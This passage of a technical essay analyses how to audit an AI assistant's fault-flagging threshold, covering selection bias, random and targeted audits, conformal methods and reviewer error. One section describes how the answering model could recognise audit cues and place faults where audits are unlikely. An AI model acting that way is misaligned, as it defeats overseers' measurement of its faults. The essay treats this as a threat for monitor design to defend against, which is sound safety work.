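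Both versions require the company to choose a plausible range for a ratio. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) generalizes this approach by limiting how far hidden factors can change the selection probabilities. Without limits, its bounds become Manski's. In the example with π and m at 1%, the two ends of the Manski interval correspond to r values of about 1/10,000 and 101.

### Why a weak connection matters

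Even a tiny correlation between labels and misses can cause a large error. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact formula for the error of an unweighted sample average, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains. The error is the product of three factors:

(correlation between selection and outcome) × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where f is the share of cases in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If f and the true miss rate are both 1%, the second and third factors multiply to 0.99. A correlation of −0.005 therefore halves the observed miss rate, from 1% to 0.5%. In the sensitivity formula, this corresponds to an r of about 0.5.

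Meng also calculates how large a random sample would have the same average squared error. For this correlation and a 1% sample, the size is about 400, whether the sample is the company's 1,000 labels or 100,000 labels from ten million outputs. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives a US election example in which 2.3 million survey responses, from about 1% of eligible voters, estimated Donald Trump's vote share no more accurately than a random sample of about 400 would have.

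More labels also make the wrong estimate look more certain. With 1,000 labels and an observed rate of 0.5%, the usual 95% margin is 0.44 percentage points, so the interval just excludes the true 1%. With 10,000 labels from a proportionally larger stream, the margin shrinks to 0.14 points. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, shows more generally that if the sampled share and the correlation stay fixed in a close race, the error measured in standard errors grows in proportion to √n.

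Biased labels may still be useful for other purposes. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that Meng's framework applies only to estimating a population value and does not account for measurement error. They argue that a large COVID-19 survey criticized on these grounds performed well for its intended goals. Similarly, a company can detect a new fault from a sudden rise in complaints, even if it cannot establish the miss rate from them. This works only if the rise isn't due to customers becoming more willing to complain.

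### Evidence about the ratio

A small random audit alongside the other labels provides direct evidence about r. Suppose customers rate many outputs and 0.5% of the rated ones are misses, while a random draw of 1,000 outputs contains ten misses. The estimate of r is the ratio of the odds, (0.005/0.995)/(0.01/0.99), or about 0.5. But ten misses in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between 0.48% and 1.83%, at 95% confidence, so r could be anywhere from 0.27 to 1.04. Unweighted ACI on the ratings would then settle at a true miss rate between just under 1% and 3.6%.

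The random audit estimates the miss rate without the ratings. The ratings add information only if r is stable enough for earlier audits to correct today's ratings. It may not be, because r can change with the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the high-scoring faults, and customers may be less likely to notice the subtle ones that remain.

The company can avoid estimating r by combining the two sources in one update. Let K_t be 1 if a customer reports an output and a reviewer confirms that it is a miss, and 0 otherwise. The update is

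τ_{t+1} = τ_t + γ(α − K_t − (1 − K_t)m_t A_t/p_t).

Each confirmed report counts once, and the random audits are used to estimate how many misses nobody reported. The estimated total is correct on average no matter who complains, as long as the audit draw does not depend on faults or reports. If customers report 400 of the 1,000 misses, the standard deviation of the estimated total falls from 315 to 244. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) likewise proposes combining a large non-random sample with survey data to reduce selection bias.

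Differences between reviewers are another source of evidence. Manski describes three clinicians whose records bound patients' survival probability at 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If their patients have the same survival probability, it must lie in all three intervals, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.6. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) derives bounds of this type for missing labels and proves that they cannot be narrowed under the same assumptions.

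A company could assign outputs to review teams at random and compare teams that check different shares. If one team checked 90% of its outputs and found misses in 0.8% of all outputs assigned to it, the miss rate for every team would be at most 10.8%, even if all the unchecked outputs were misses. The bound becomes exact when a team checks everything it receives. With 1,000 audits, the company could give one team 1,000 random outputs to check in full, which is a random audit.

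When auditors choose their own cases, the company could also plant outputs with known faults in the queue and count how many the auditors pick. This measures r for the planted faults, but real faults may be harder to recognize.

### When someone can predict the audits

Choosing audits at random can still produce selective labels if the software makes the choice before the assistant answers and reveals it. Requests chosen for audit might carry an extra data field or pass through a different server. A user or the AI model that writes the answers could learn to recognize such a cue.

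Suppose the cue appears with 90% of the outputs chosen for audit and 5% of the others, and that faults occur only when it is absent. With a 1% audit rate, the chance that a faulty output is audited falls to

(0.01 × 0.1)/(0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.106%.

The weighted update still counts each audited miss as 100, although each one now represents about 940. With enough faults, the update would settle at a true miss rate of 9.4%. In the running example, the target allows about ten audited misses, but the auditors would find only about three even if the system released all 3,000 faults, so the threshold would rise.

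An attacker gains much less from knowing the audit probabilities than from knowing which outputs will be audited. An attacker who knows the 4% and 0.5% audit rates in the earlier example can aim for low suspicion scores, but each audited miss in the low-scoring group counts as 200, so the estimated total is still correct on average. The estimate is less precise, however. If all 1,000 misses are in the low-scoring group, the estimate's standard deviation is about 446 misses, compared with 315 for a uniform 1% audit.

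Drawing the audit sample after release prevents these leaks. If the company has to draw it earlier, it can train a model to predict its draws from everything users and the assistant could observe. Predictions reliably better than chance reveal a leak. Failure to beat chance is weaker evidence that there is none, since the cue may be something the company did not record.

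## How few audits are enough, and where should they be spent?

A company needs about 1,600 random audits to tell a miss rate of 1% from one of 1.5%, whatever algorithm adjusts its threshold. At a 1% miss rate, 1,600 audits should find about 16 misses, with a standard deviation of 4. At 1.5% they should find about 24, which is two standard deviations higher. In general, detecting a rise of d above the target α at two standard deviations takes about 4α/d² audits. Telling 1% from 2% therefore takes about 400 audits, and telling 1% from 1.1% takes about 40,000.

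Even 1,600 audits is a low estimate. When the true miss rate is 1.5%, about half of all samples of that size contain fewer than 24 misses. The company would need about 5,300 audits to be wrong at most 5% of the time in either direction.

The running example has only 1,000 audits, so the expected number of misses is 10 at the target rate and 15 at a rate of 1.5%. An alarm triggered by 13 or more misses would go off in about 21% of samples when the system was on target, and would fail to go off in about 27% of samples when the rate was 1.5%. If nothing distinguishes one released output from another before the audit, no other rule can lower one of these error rates without raising the other.

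The same limit applies to ACI, even though it does not estimate the miss rate explicitly. ACI should lower a threshold that misses 1.5% of outputs and keep one that misses 1%, but it can distinguish the two only from the verdicts.

The formula 4α/d² does not depend on T, the number of outputs. A company with a hundred times as many outputs therefore needs no more audits for the same precision, and can check a much smaller share of them.

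### Letting the audit share shrink

For random audits, the slack (τ_1 + g)/(gN) and the noise √(α/N) derived earlier also depend on T only through N, the expected number of audits.

Suppose the company sets p = T^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, and γ = gp, so that an audited miss always lowers the threshold by about g. The expected number of audits is then T^(1−a), which grows without limit as runs get longer. The slack, the noise and the share of outputs audited all shrink to zero. The table uses a = 1/2, α = 1%, τ_1 = 0.5 and g = 0.05.

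| Outputs T | Audit share p | Expected audits N | Slack, percentage points | Standard deviation, percentage points | Average misses up to the first audited one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.32 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 100,000 |

The last column shows the drawback of sparse audits. Each miss has probability p of being audited, so auditors first see a new kind of fault after an average of 1/p cases. Over 100 million outputs, 10,000 extra misses hardly change the average, but each one is still a faulty answer, so a company may want more audits than the long-run guarantee requires.

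The company doesn't have to know T in advance. It can audit output t with probability t^(−a), use the step size γ_t = g·t^(−a), and cap the threshold at 1. Dividing each update by its step size and summing bounds the slack by (1 + g)/(g·T^(1−a)), which still shrinks to zero. The average audit error also converges to zero with probability one, because the variances of the weighted terms, each divided by t², have a finite sum. The argument fails when the audit probability falls as fast as 1/t.

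### Label-efficient prediction

Learning theorists studied this trade-off before conformal prediction researchers did. In their setting, a forecaster receives predictions from K experts in each round, makes its own, and observes the true outcome only if it requests it. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds on the forecaster's regret, which is how many more errors it makes than the best expert.

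*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) states the lower bound as c·T·√(ln(K − 1)/N), where c is a constant. Some stream forces at least this much expected regret on a forecaster that requests N labels in T rounds. Dividing by T gives a bound on average regret proportional to √(ln(K − 1)/N), so halving this bound takes four times as many labels, however long the run is. The misses in the running example are easier to estimate than the outcomes in this worst case because their noise is √(α/N), which at α = 1% is a tenth of 1/√N.

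Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved that, over T rounds, a query rate of order (ln T)(ln ln T)²/T is enough for Hannan consistency, which means that average regret falls to zero with probability one. The total number of queries is then of order (ln T)(ln ln T)², which grows only about 2.3-fold between 100,000 rounds and 100 million. But Hannan consistency is a guarantee about the limit and doesn't bound how long regret takes to become small.

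A label is worth more if it arrives before the decision. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) considers queries that reveal the best action for a round in time to take it, like a review that can stop a faulty output before release. When the learner gets feedback in only the k of T rounds it queries, ordinary label-efficient prediction has regret of order T/√k, and these stronger queries reduce it to the smaller of T/√k and T²/k². With 100,000 rounds and 10,000 queries, the two terms are 1,000 and 100. The improvement starts at about T^(2/3) queries, or 2,154 here, so a company with 1,000 reviews would get no improvement in the rate.

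### Predict or query, never both

Skalse and colleagues adapted the label-efficient forecaster to a harsher setting, where each request for a label replaces a prediction. The system therefore gets no label to check the sets it issues against. Their motivating case is a safety monitor that is cheap to run, handles most inputs itself and passes a few to a person or a stronger model, so only those few are labeled.

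The OCPQ algorithm (online conformal prediction with queries) chooses a threshold m from a finite list M of values between 0 and 1. Its prediction set contains every label whose estimated probability is within m of the most likely label's. The set normally holds one label at m = 0 and holds every label at m = 1. Raising m therefore makes the system more cautious, whereas in flagging, lowering τ_t does.

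OCPQ gives each threshold a reward in each round. If the threshold's set contains the true label, the reward is 1 − m(1 − β), where the user picks β to set the level of coverage. If the set omits the label, the reward is 0. Querying also gives a reward of 0. With β = 0.75, the reward for a correct set is 1 at m = 0, 0.9 at m = 0.4 and 0.75 at m = 1. The reward is therefore highest for the tightest threshold that still covers the true label.

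One round works as follows.

1. With probability ε, the system queries. From the true label it can calculate the reward that every threshold would have earned, and it adds 1 − (1 − reward)/ε to each threshold's running score.
2. Otherwise, it draws a threshold at random, with probability proportional to exp(η × running score), where η is a learning rate. It issues that threshold's set, sees nothing, and adds 1 to every running score.

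In a round without a query, every score rises by 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the system learns only from queries. The running scores are still correct on average. Suppose ε = 5% and a threshold's true reward is 0.9. Its score changes by 1 − 0.1/0.05 = −1 in a query round and by +1 otherwise, so the average change is 0.05 × (−1) + 0.95 × 1 = 0.9. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to the shortfall from a perfect reward. Weighting the reward itself would also be correct on average, but it would sometimes add as much as 20 in one round, and the regret proof requires additions of at most 1.

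### Why the regret grows as T^(2/3)

Skalse and colleagues bound the expected regret, measured in reward against the best fixed threshold, by

ln|M|/η + εT + ηT/ε,

where |M| is the number of thresholds. The middle term is the reward lost to queries. The other two are the cost of learning from few labels. More queries raise the first cost and lower the second, and the choice ε = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3)√ln|M| balances them. The bound becomes (2√ln|M| + 1)·T^(2/3), with only T^(2/3) queries expected in T rounds.

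No algorithm can achieve a slower growth rate in this setting. The proof uses the theory of partial monitoring, which covers games where an action may not reveal its own reward. In any such game with finitely many actions and outcomes, the best possible worst-case regret is constant or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T. Here, the learner can use queries to compare any two thresholds, so the best possible regret grows more slowly than T. But only queries reveal anything, and a query is never the best action, so gathering information always adds to regret. The best possible regret therefore grows as T^(2/3). The exception is β = 1, where a set of all labels always earns the maximum reward. The lower bound also does not apply to a company that can audit outputs after releasing them, because it does not lose a prediction with each audit.

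The regret bound turns into a coverage bound because the threshold m = 1 always covers and earns β in every round. The system's total reward is therefore at least βT minus its regret. No round earns more than 1, and only rounds with a correct set earn anything, so expected coverage is at least

β − (2√ln|M| + 1)/T^(1/3).

With 32 thresholds, the deficit is 23 percentage points at T = 8,584 rounds, 10 points at 100,000 and 4.7 points at one million. It falls to 1 point only at about 105 million rounds, and because β cannot exceed 1, the formula cannot guarantee 99% coverage before then. For a single run at 95% confidence, the deficit at one million rounds is about 13 points.

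Counting a query as a failure is too strict for flagging, because a reviewer who receives the output can stop a fault. If queries are not counted as misses, the "+1" disappears. At T = 100,000, OCPQ would then make about 2,150 queries and could exceed its target by 8.0 points. With the same number of reviews and g = 0.05, the weighted threshold rule with random extra flags could exceed the target by about 0.5 points. OCPQ's proof assumes the worst case for the size of each shortfall, so its bound does not improve when misses are rare. In exchange, OCPQ has a guarantee on its reward relative to the best fixed threshold, which the weighted rule's miss-rate bound does not provide.

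### A test on safety prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts to language models. A small language model, DistilBERT, sorted each prompt into one of 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for different kinds of risk. The researchers trained it only on plainly worded prompts. Its accuracy on a separate test set was 78.5% for plain prompts and 59.1% for adversarial ones, which people or software had rewritten to disguise the request.

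The experiment used two separate streams, one of 8,584 plain prompts and one of 6,404 adversarial prompts, and ran each ten times. OCPQ queried about 4.9% of the plain prompts (roughly 420) and 5.4% of the adversarial ones (roughly 345). Coverage stayed above the theoretical bound in both streams, although the adversarial stream needed larger sets for the same coverage.

With β = 0.75 on the adversarial stream, going from 8 thresholds to 64 cut the average set from 5.75 labels to 2.99 and lowered coverage from 77.6% to 72.1%. Using more than 64 changed little. A finer list lets the algorithm settle on a threshold that a coarse list skips over. Overall coverage was well above the formula's guarantees of 54% with 8 thresholds and 48% with 64. Because queries count as failures, coverage was higher still among the prompts that received a set, at about 82% and 76%.

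They also compared OCPQ with ACI, which started from 2,141 labelled plain prompts and received the true label after every prediction. ACI produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the researchers found the gap surprisingly small given that OCPQ received only about one label in twenty.

Two features of the test limit what a company setting a flagging threshold can learn from it. First, each stream's prompts differed from the training data but came in random order, so their distribution did not change during the run and a good fixed threshold would have worked throughout. Second, ACI's coverage targets ranged from 65% to 95%. At a 1% error target, or 99% coverage, 345 queries would reveal only three or four errors. Another experiment switched from 10,000 ordinary photographs to 20,000 corrupted ones during the run. Coverage dropped but soon recovered, with 965 queries expected in the whole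 run.

β is hard to choose in practice. On several image datasets, many values of β made either m = 0 or m = 1 the best threshold, so the algorithm drifted toward single labels or toward sets containing every label. Actual coverage was also often well above β, which made the sets larger than necessary. An adaptive version estimates past coverage from its queries and resets β at the start of each period, and each period is as long as all the earlier ones combined. If the target is 90% and coverage so far is 95%, the next β is 85%. This brought coverage closer to the target, especially on the harder datasets, but Skalse and colleagues do not prove that coverage converges to the target.

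### Spending audits where misses are likely

OCPQ queries every input with the same probability, but a company can use its suspicion scores to audit some outputs more often than others. Suppose group i contains a share w_i of the released outputs, with miss rate μ_i and audit probability p_i. Per output, the variance of the weighted miss count is the sum of w_i μ_i/p_i over the groups, minus the overall miss rate, and only the sum depends on how the company allocates its audits.

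One more audit in group i reduces this variance in proportion to μ_i/p_i². The best allocation makes this reduction equal in every group, since otherwise the company could lower the variance by moving an audit from one group to another. The audit probability should therefore be proportional to √μ_i, the square root of the chance of a miss. Survey statisticians call a closely related rule Neyman allocation.

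Suppose that, of 100,000 released outputs, 10% have a miss rate of 8% and the other 90% have a miss rate of 0.2%. The first group contains 800 misses and the second 180. With a budget of 1% of outputs, the square-root rule audits 4.13% of the first group and 0.65% of the second. This reduces the variance term from 0.98 under uniform auditing to 0.47. Uniform auditing would need more than twice as many audits to reach the same variance.

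The table compares four ways to spend the 1,000 audits. Its last column gives the limit on the expected miss rate for a 1% target and a starting threshold of 0.5. The step size is chosen so that each audited miss lowers the threshold by at most about 0.05.

| Allocation | High-risk group | Low-risk group | Misses found | Standard deviation of estimated total | Largest weight | Limit on expected miss rate |
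|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 1% | 10 | 311 | 100 | 2.1% |
| Square root of miss rate | 4.13% | 0.65% | 34 | 214 | 153 | 2.7% |
| Proportional to miss rate | 8.16% | 0.20% | 66 | 311 | 490 | 6.4% |
| High-risk group only | 10% | 0% | 80 | 85, for that group alone | 10 | None |

Auditing in proportion to the miss rate gives an estimate exactly as noisy as uniform auditing does. It finds almost seven times as many misses, but each miss found in the low-risk group adds 490 to the estimated total.

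The square-root rule improves the estimate but weakens the worst-case limit, because that limit depends on the smallest audit probability, which the rule lowers from 1% to 0.65%. If the company kept the step size at 0.0005, the limit would rise only from 2.10% to 2.15%, but a miss in the low-risk group would lower the threshold by 0.077 rather than 0.05.

The rule also needs miss rates, which the company has to guess from scores and past audits. If the low-risk group's true miss rate rose above about 1.3%, the square-root allocation would give a noisier estimate than uniform auditing. At 2%, its variance would be about 14% higher.

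Giving the low-risk group no audits is far more dangerous. Suppose a software update raised that group's miss rate from 0.2% to 5% and left the high-risk group unchanged. Total misses would rise from 980 to 5,300, but the estimate would stay near 800, so the threshold would not adjust to the increase.

A probability floor prevents this. For instance, the company could spread half its budget evenly and direct the other half by risk. Every released output would then have at least a 0.5% chance of an audit, so no weight could exceed 200, and the variance term would be at most twice that of uniform auditing, however wrong the risk estimates were. In the example, the square-root rule already stays above this floor.

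### Why targeting cannot help in the worst case

Targeting audits helps only if the scores are informative. An attacker who knows the audit probabilities can aim for the outputs least likely to be audited. For a given budget, uniform auditing maximizes the smallest audit probability, so it is the best plan against such an attacker.

Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that adaptive querying cannot improve on a fixed rate for OCPQ in their adversarial setting. When the query probability q_t may change from round to round, their regret bound contains the sum of 1/q_t. For a fixed total of queries, this sum is smallest when every q_t is equal. If half the rounds had a query probability of 0.5% and half had 1.5%, the average of 1/q_t would be 133, compared with 100 for a constant 1%. However, their proof shows only that a fixed rate minimizes the upper bound, which leaves open whether an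 adaptive rule could have lower regret than its bound suggests. In label-efficient prediction, adaptive querying does not improve on a fixed rate in the worst case, and Castro and colleagues describe the optimal worst-case strategy as flipping a coin without regard to past performance.

Their own algorithm can ask for fewer outcomes on an easier stream. It weights each expert by past accuracy and asks for the outcome with probability min(4x(1 − x) + η/3, 1), where x is the weighted share of experts who predict 1. It always asks when the weight is evenly split, asks about 36% of the time at a 90–10 split, and rarely asks when the experts nearly agree. On every stream, it satisfies the standard expected-regret bound for a forecaster that sees every outcome.

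The term η/3 sets a minimum rate at which the algorithm queries labels. With 32 experts and 100,000 rounds, η is about 0.017, so the algorithm queries at least 0.56% of the time even when all the experts agree. If one expert is better than all the others by at least Δ in expected loss in every round, the number of labels is about √T/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, the number is proportional to T, as the lower bound requires for regret of order √T.

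A flagging system could treat each possible threshold as an expert. Two thresholds disagree only about outputs whose scores lie between them, so the rule would concentrate audits on scores where the choice of threshold is still unsettled. The saving is uncertain, however, because thresholds that differ on few outputs also have a small Δ. If the best threshold made 0.05 fewer errors per output than the next best, √T/Δ² would be about 126,000 labels for 100,000 outputs, so the theorem would guarantee no saving. This kind of regret also weights unnecessary flags and misses equally, so the algorithm is not designed to achieve a 1% miss rate.

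### A robot that asks for help

Zhao and colleagues developed intermittent quantile tracking for ConformalDAgger, a robotics method that uses targeted feedback. It builds on DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which a robot imitates a human expert, collects corrections while it works, and retrains on them. In ConformalDAgger, the robot surrounds each planned action with a prediction interval for what the expert would do, and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

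Feedback comes from two sources. In the main experiments, the human intervenes at random with probability 20% at every time step, whether or not the robot asks. In simulation, the robot's chance of asking rises smoothly with the interval's width. It is about 2% at a width of 0.02, 50% at 0.06 and 98% at 0.10. If the two sources act independently, the chance of feedback at these widths is about 21%, 60% and 99%. Each observed error is weighted by one over the chance of feedback, which is always at least 20%, so the weight never exceeds 5.

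The random interventions are essential because the interval widens only after feedback shows an error. If the expert changes strategy while the intervals are still narrow, a robot that requests feedback only when its intervals are wide will almost never request it, and so will have little chance of detecting its mistake. With a 20% floor on the probability of intervention, the human corrects the robot after five errors on average.

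In the simulated task, a robot carried a cup to the expert's preferred place, which changed partway through 15 rounds of deployment. In the round of the change, expert feedback rose from about 20% to 60% of time steps under ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when several trained copies of the robot's policy disagree. ConformalDAgger's miscoverage peaked at 40% and settled at about 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's reached 100% and settled at about 40%. The extra corrections also brought the retrained robot closer to the expert's new behaviour.

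The advantage appeared mainly when the expert changed, and the methods performed similarly when the expert stayed the same or the robot started from a new position. Zhao and colleagues tuned the request thresholds by hand so that every method would ask rarely at first, and they averaged their results over five random seeds.

A repeat of the comparison used a real robotic arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. The human first demonstrated straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger requested more help after the switch, and after retraining the arm produced a clearer zigzag than it did with EnsembleDAgger. LazyDAgger, another method, requested a similar amount of help in some runs but none in others, so it gathered less data on the new strategy.

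A company could borrow the idea by auditing more often after an audited miss, since the audit probability is allowed to depend on anything recorded before the draw. But its budget allows few extra audits. Raising the audit rate from 1% to 5% for the next 2,000 outputs would add 80 audits each time. The company expects about ten audited misses even when it is on target, so this would add about 800 audits in total.

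### Catching faults is a different aim

Reviewers can also use checks to repair answers before users see them, but the best checks for that purpose are different. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that even ranking answers by risk is not enough, because a reviewer can fix some errors much more easily than others. A wrong figure copied from a table has an obvious correction, while an answer that overstates the scope of the evidence may need a complete rewrite.

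Park and colleagues built a test of 720 answers from financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by risk, ease of repair and severity together left 60.0%, the minimum possible, because 144 reviews can reach at most 40% of 360 wrong answers. But the combined ranking selected about 102 wrong answers with a definite correction, compared with about 43 for risk alone. The researchers planted the errors themselves and set the ease-of-repair values by error type, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to real reviewers.

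Such a queue gives no estimate of the misses below its cutoff, so a company using one still needs to audit a random sample of the outputs below the cutoff. In the two-group example, 500 reviews of high-risk outputs plus 500 random audits of the remainder would find about 45 misses, and the estimated total would have a standard deviation of 431. Allocating the audits by the square-root rule would find 34 misses but reduce that standard deviation to 214.

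## What happens when audit verdicts are late or wrong?

ACI keeps the recorded miss rate near its target, so reviewers' mistakes push the true miss rate away from it. Suppose that reviewers overlook a share e of the faults they audit and wrongly fault a share f of the sound outputs. Let μ be the true miss rate and c the share of all outputs that are both sound and released. The recorded miss rate then averages

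(1 − e)μ + cf.

When the threshold settles, this equals α, and solving for μ gives

μ = (α − cf)/(1 − e).

With a 1% target, the true rate would settle at 1.43% if reviewers missed 30% of faults and never faulted a sound output. If they also wrongly faulted 0.5% of sound outputs, and c were 0.94 as in the running example, the true rate would be about 0.76%. The two kinds of mistake cancel when reviewers wrongly fault about 0.32% of sound outputs.

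The threshold's floor still holds, so the earlier limit of 2.1% applies to the expected recorded rate. With e = 30% and f = 0, the limit on the true rate is 2.1%/0.7, or 3.0%, and a system that released every fault would also meet that limit.

Because sound outputs far outnumber misses, false alarms affect the recorded rate much more than oversights do. Near the target, one more percentage point of f adds 0.94 points to the recorded rate, while one more point of e removes only 0.01. If cf exceeds α, the recorded rate is above the target even when the system misses nothing. The threshold then falls and the system flags more outputs, which shrinks c until cf is no larger than α. With f = 2%, at most half of all outputs can be sound and released, and with f = 10%, at most a tenth.

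An e of 30% may be optimistic. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). If the company's auditors overlooked 70% of faults and raised no false alarms, the formula would give a miss rate of 3.3%, but only 3% of outputs are faulty, so the threshold would rise until the system flagged nothing.

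Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argued in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that, with a fixed calibration set, prediction sets still cover the true label unless the noise is adversarial. Random wrong labels tend to fit the model badly, which raises the conformal scores and widens the sets. In flagging, auditors' false alarms have this effect, but a fault they overlook has the opposite effect because it is labeled "sound", which always scores 0.

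### Correcting verdicts with known error rates

A company that knows e and f can correct each verdict. Let v be 1 if the reviewer faults an audited output and 0 otherwise. On average, v is 1 − e for a faulty output and f for a sound one, so the corrected value

(v − f)/(1 − e − f)

averages 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one. The weighted update can use this value in place of m_t, as long as e + f is below 1. With e = 30%, f = 0.5% and a 1% audit rate, each "faulty" verdict counts as about 143 misses and each "sound" verdict as −0.7. The limit on the expected true miss rate is then 2.14%, almost the same as with perfect reviewers. The estimate is noisier, however. At 1,000 misses, its standard deviation rises from 315 to about 490.

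*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* derives a correction for uniform noise, where a label chosen at random replaces the true one with a known probability. With two labels, the correction reduces to the formula above with e and f both equal to half that probability. In a test on ImageNet with a 10% error target and 15% noise, uncorrected ACI's coverage was 8.4 percentage points off target, and its sets averaged 171 labels. The correction reduced the gap to 0.2 points and the average set to 13 labels.

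### Corrupted feedback

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, allow any pattern of wrong reports. Let F be the number of false reports of a miss and O the number of overlooked misses. They prove that uncorrected ACI's miscoverage rate differs from the target by at most the usual slack plus

|F − O|/T + max{αO, (1 − α)F}/T.

The first part measures the imbalance between the two kinds of mistake. The second part accounts for drift, because wrong verdicts can keep pushing the threshold after it has left the range of possible scores.

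Their filtering method removes the drift by replacing reports that must be false with the known truth. When the cut-off is at or above the highest possible score, the prediction set contains every answer, so a reported miss must be false. When the cut-off is below 0, the set is empty, so a report of coverage must be false. Filtering doesn't require knowing the error rates, but mistakes made while the cut-off is within range still count in full. Flagging systems already have the half of this filter that handles the full set, since the software records m_t = 0 for every flagged output, but they have no counterpart to the half that handles the empty set.

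Another method, active compensation, adds a correction for mistakes within the range. To learn how often reports are wrong, the system sometimes issues a set containing every answer or an empty set, since it knows the correct report for both. A share 1 − α of these probes are full sets and the rest are empty, so the probes themselves have about the target error rate.

The researchers adapt compensation to two kinds of mistake. In the first, each report is wrong independently with probability p, where p is below one half. The system estimates p from an initial block of probes, then applies the correction above with e = f = p. In the second, reports stay right or wrong for long stretches, as with a faulty sensor. The system probes at the start of each block of Δ steps and assumes that the reports' status doesn't change until the next probe. The main error term is the largest number of steps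 in any block whose status differs from the probed one, divided by Δ. The paper also describes this number as a limit on status changes, but limiting changes would not be enough, because a single change just after a probe can make every remaining correction in the block wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested independent mistakes on 10,000 images from 100 classes, with a 10% error target and 50 probes, and averaged the results over 10,000 trials. Uncorrected ACI's coverage rose close to 100%, and its sets contained nearly all the classes. Filtering reduced the excess, and compensation kept coverage close to 90%. The miss-rate formula explains the excess. When e = f = p, the true miss rate settles at (α − p)/(1 − 2p), which reaches zero when p equals the target α. With a 1% target, a 1% chance of error in each report therefore prevents the system from settling at any positive miss rate.

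The experiment on lasting mistakes used 15,557 photographs rated for visual appeal. Reports were wrong half the time, in episodes averaging 200 steps in the main test. Compensation stayed close to the target when probes were frequent and became too cautious as they grew further apart. Average set size was smallest at an intermediate spacing, because frequent probes use many full sets and rare ones leave the correction out of date.

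A company can't use either probe to measure how accurate its human auditors are. If the record shows a miss for a flagged output, the record is wrong, but the reviewer may still have been right that the output was faulty. To measure the auditors' accuracy, the company needs outputs whose correct verdict it can establish some other way.

### Estimating reviewers' error rates

One way to estimate e is to have two people review the same outputs independently and an expert settle their disagreements. The share of faults found by the first reviewer that the second also finds estimates 1 − e. In the running example, 250 flagged outputs would contain about 100 faults. If e is 30%, the first reviewer finds 70 faults, and the second finds 49 of those and misses 21. The estimate of e is then 21/70, or 30%, with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

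The same number of released outputs would contain only two or three faults, too few to estimate e. Released outputs are better for estimating f, the share of verdicts on sound outputs that are false alarms. If f = 0.5%, double review of 500 released outputs would reveal about five false alarms.

The estimate of e is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same faults. For example, if half the faults are always caught and each reviewer has a 40% chance of catching any of the others, the true e is 30%. But of the faults one reviewer finds, the other finds 83%, so e appears to be 17%. A company that corrected its verdicts with this figure would settle at a true miss rate of 1.18%.

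Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found evidence that people make such shared errors. Students who looked for cancerous cells in blood images missed 51.1% of them on average when only 10% of the images showed one. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A flagging system that meets a 1% target makes faults rare for its auditors. Double review of flagged outputs, 40% of which are faulty, may therefore underestimate how often auditors miss faults in ordinary audits.

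The company could also mix outputs with known verdicts into the audit queue and tell reviewers afterwards whether they were right. In a field experiment with 290 participants, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabelled images but raised their share among the feedback images from 20% to 50%. Participants then missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. For ACI with a 1% target, the harm from extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit of fewer misses unless the company also corrects for f.

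### Late verdicts

The software can apply each late verdict to the current threshold when it arrives. This keeps the target the same but loosens the limit on the miss rate. Suppose that at most K audited misses await a verdict at any time. Each will lower the threshold by at most γ/p_min.

A new miss can occur only while the threshold is above 0. At that moment, up to K pending misses have yet to lower it, and the current output may add one more. Even after all K + 1 verdicts arrive, the threshold is therefore above −(K + 1)γ/p_min. Counting pending misses as if their verdicts had arrived, the earlier proof gives

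E[M_T]/T ≤ α + τ_1/(γT) + (K + 1)/(p_min T).

In the running example with a 1% audit rate, γ = 0.0005 and K = 5, the floor drops from −0.05 to −0.3, and the limit on the expected miss rate rises from 2.1% to 2.6%. If the threshold were near the new floor, the system would flag about 60,000 outputs in a row, compared with 10,000 when verdicts are immediate.

The company doesn't know which pending audits are misses, but it can enforce K by flagging every output while K audits are pending. If verdicts take 100 outputs to arrive, about one audit is pending on average, and with K = 5 this rule would apply less than 1% of the time. If verdicts take 10,000 outputs, about 100 audits are pending on average, and even K = 100 would raise the limit on the miss rate to 12.1%.

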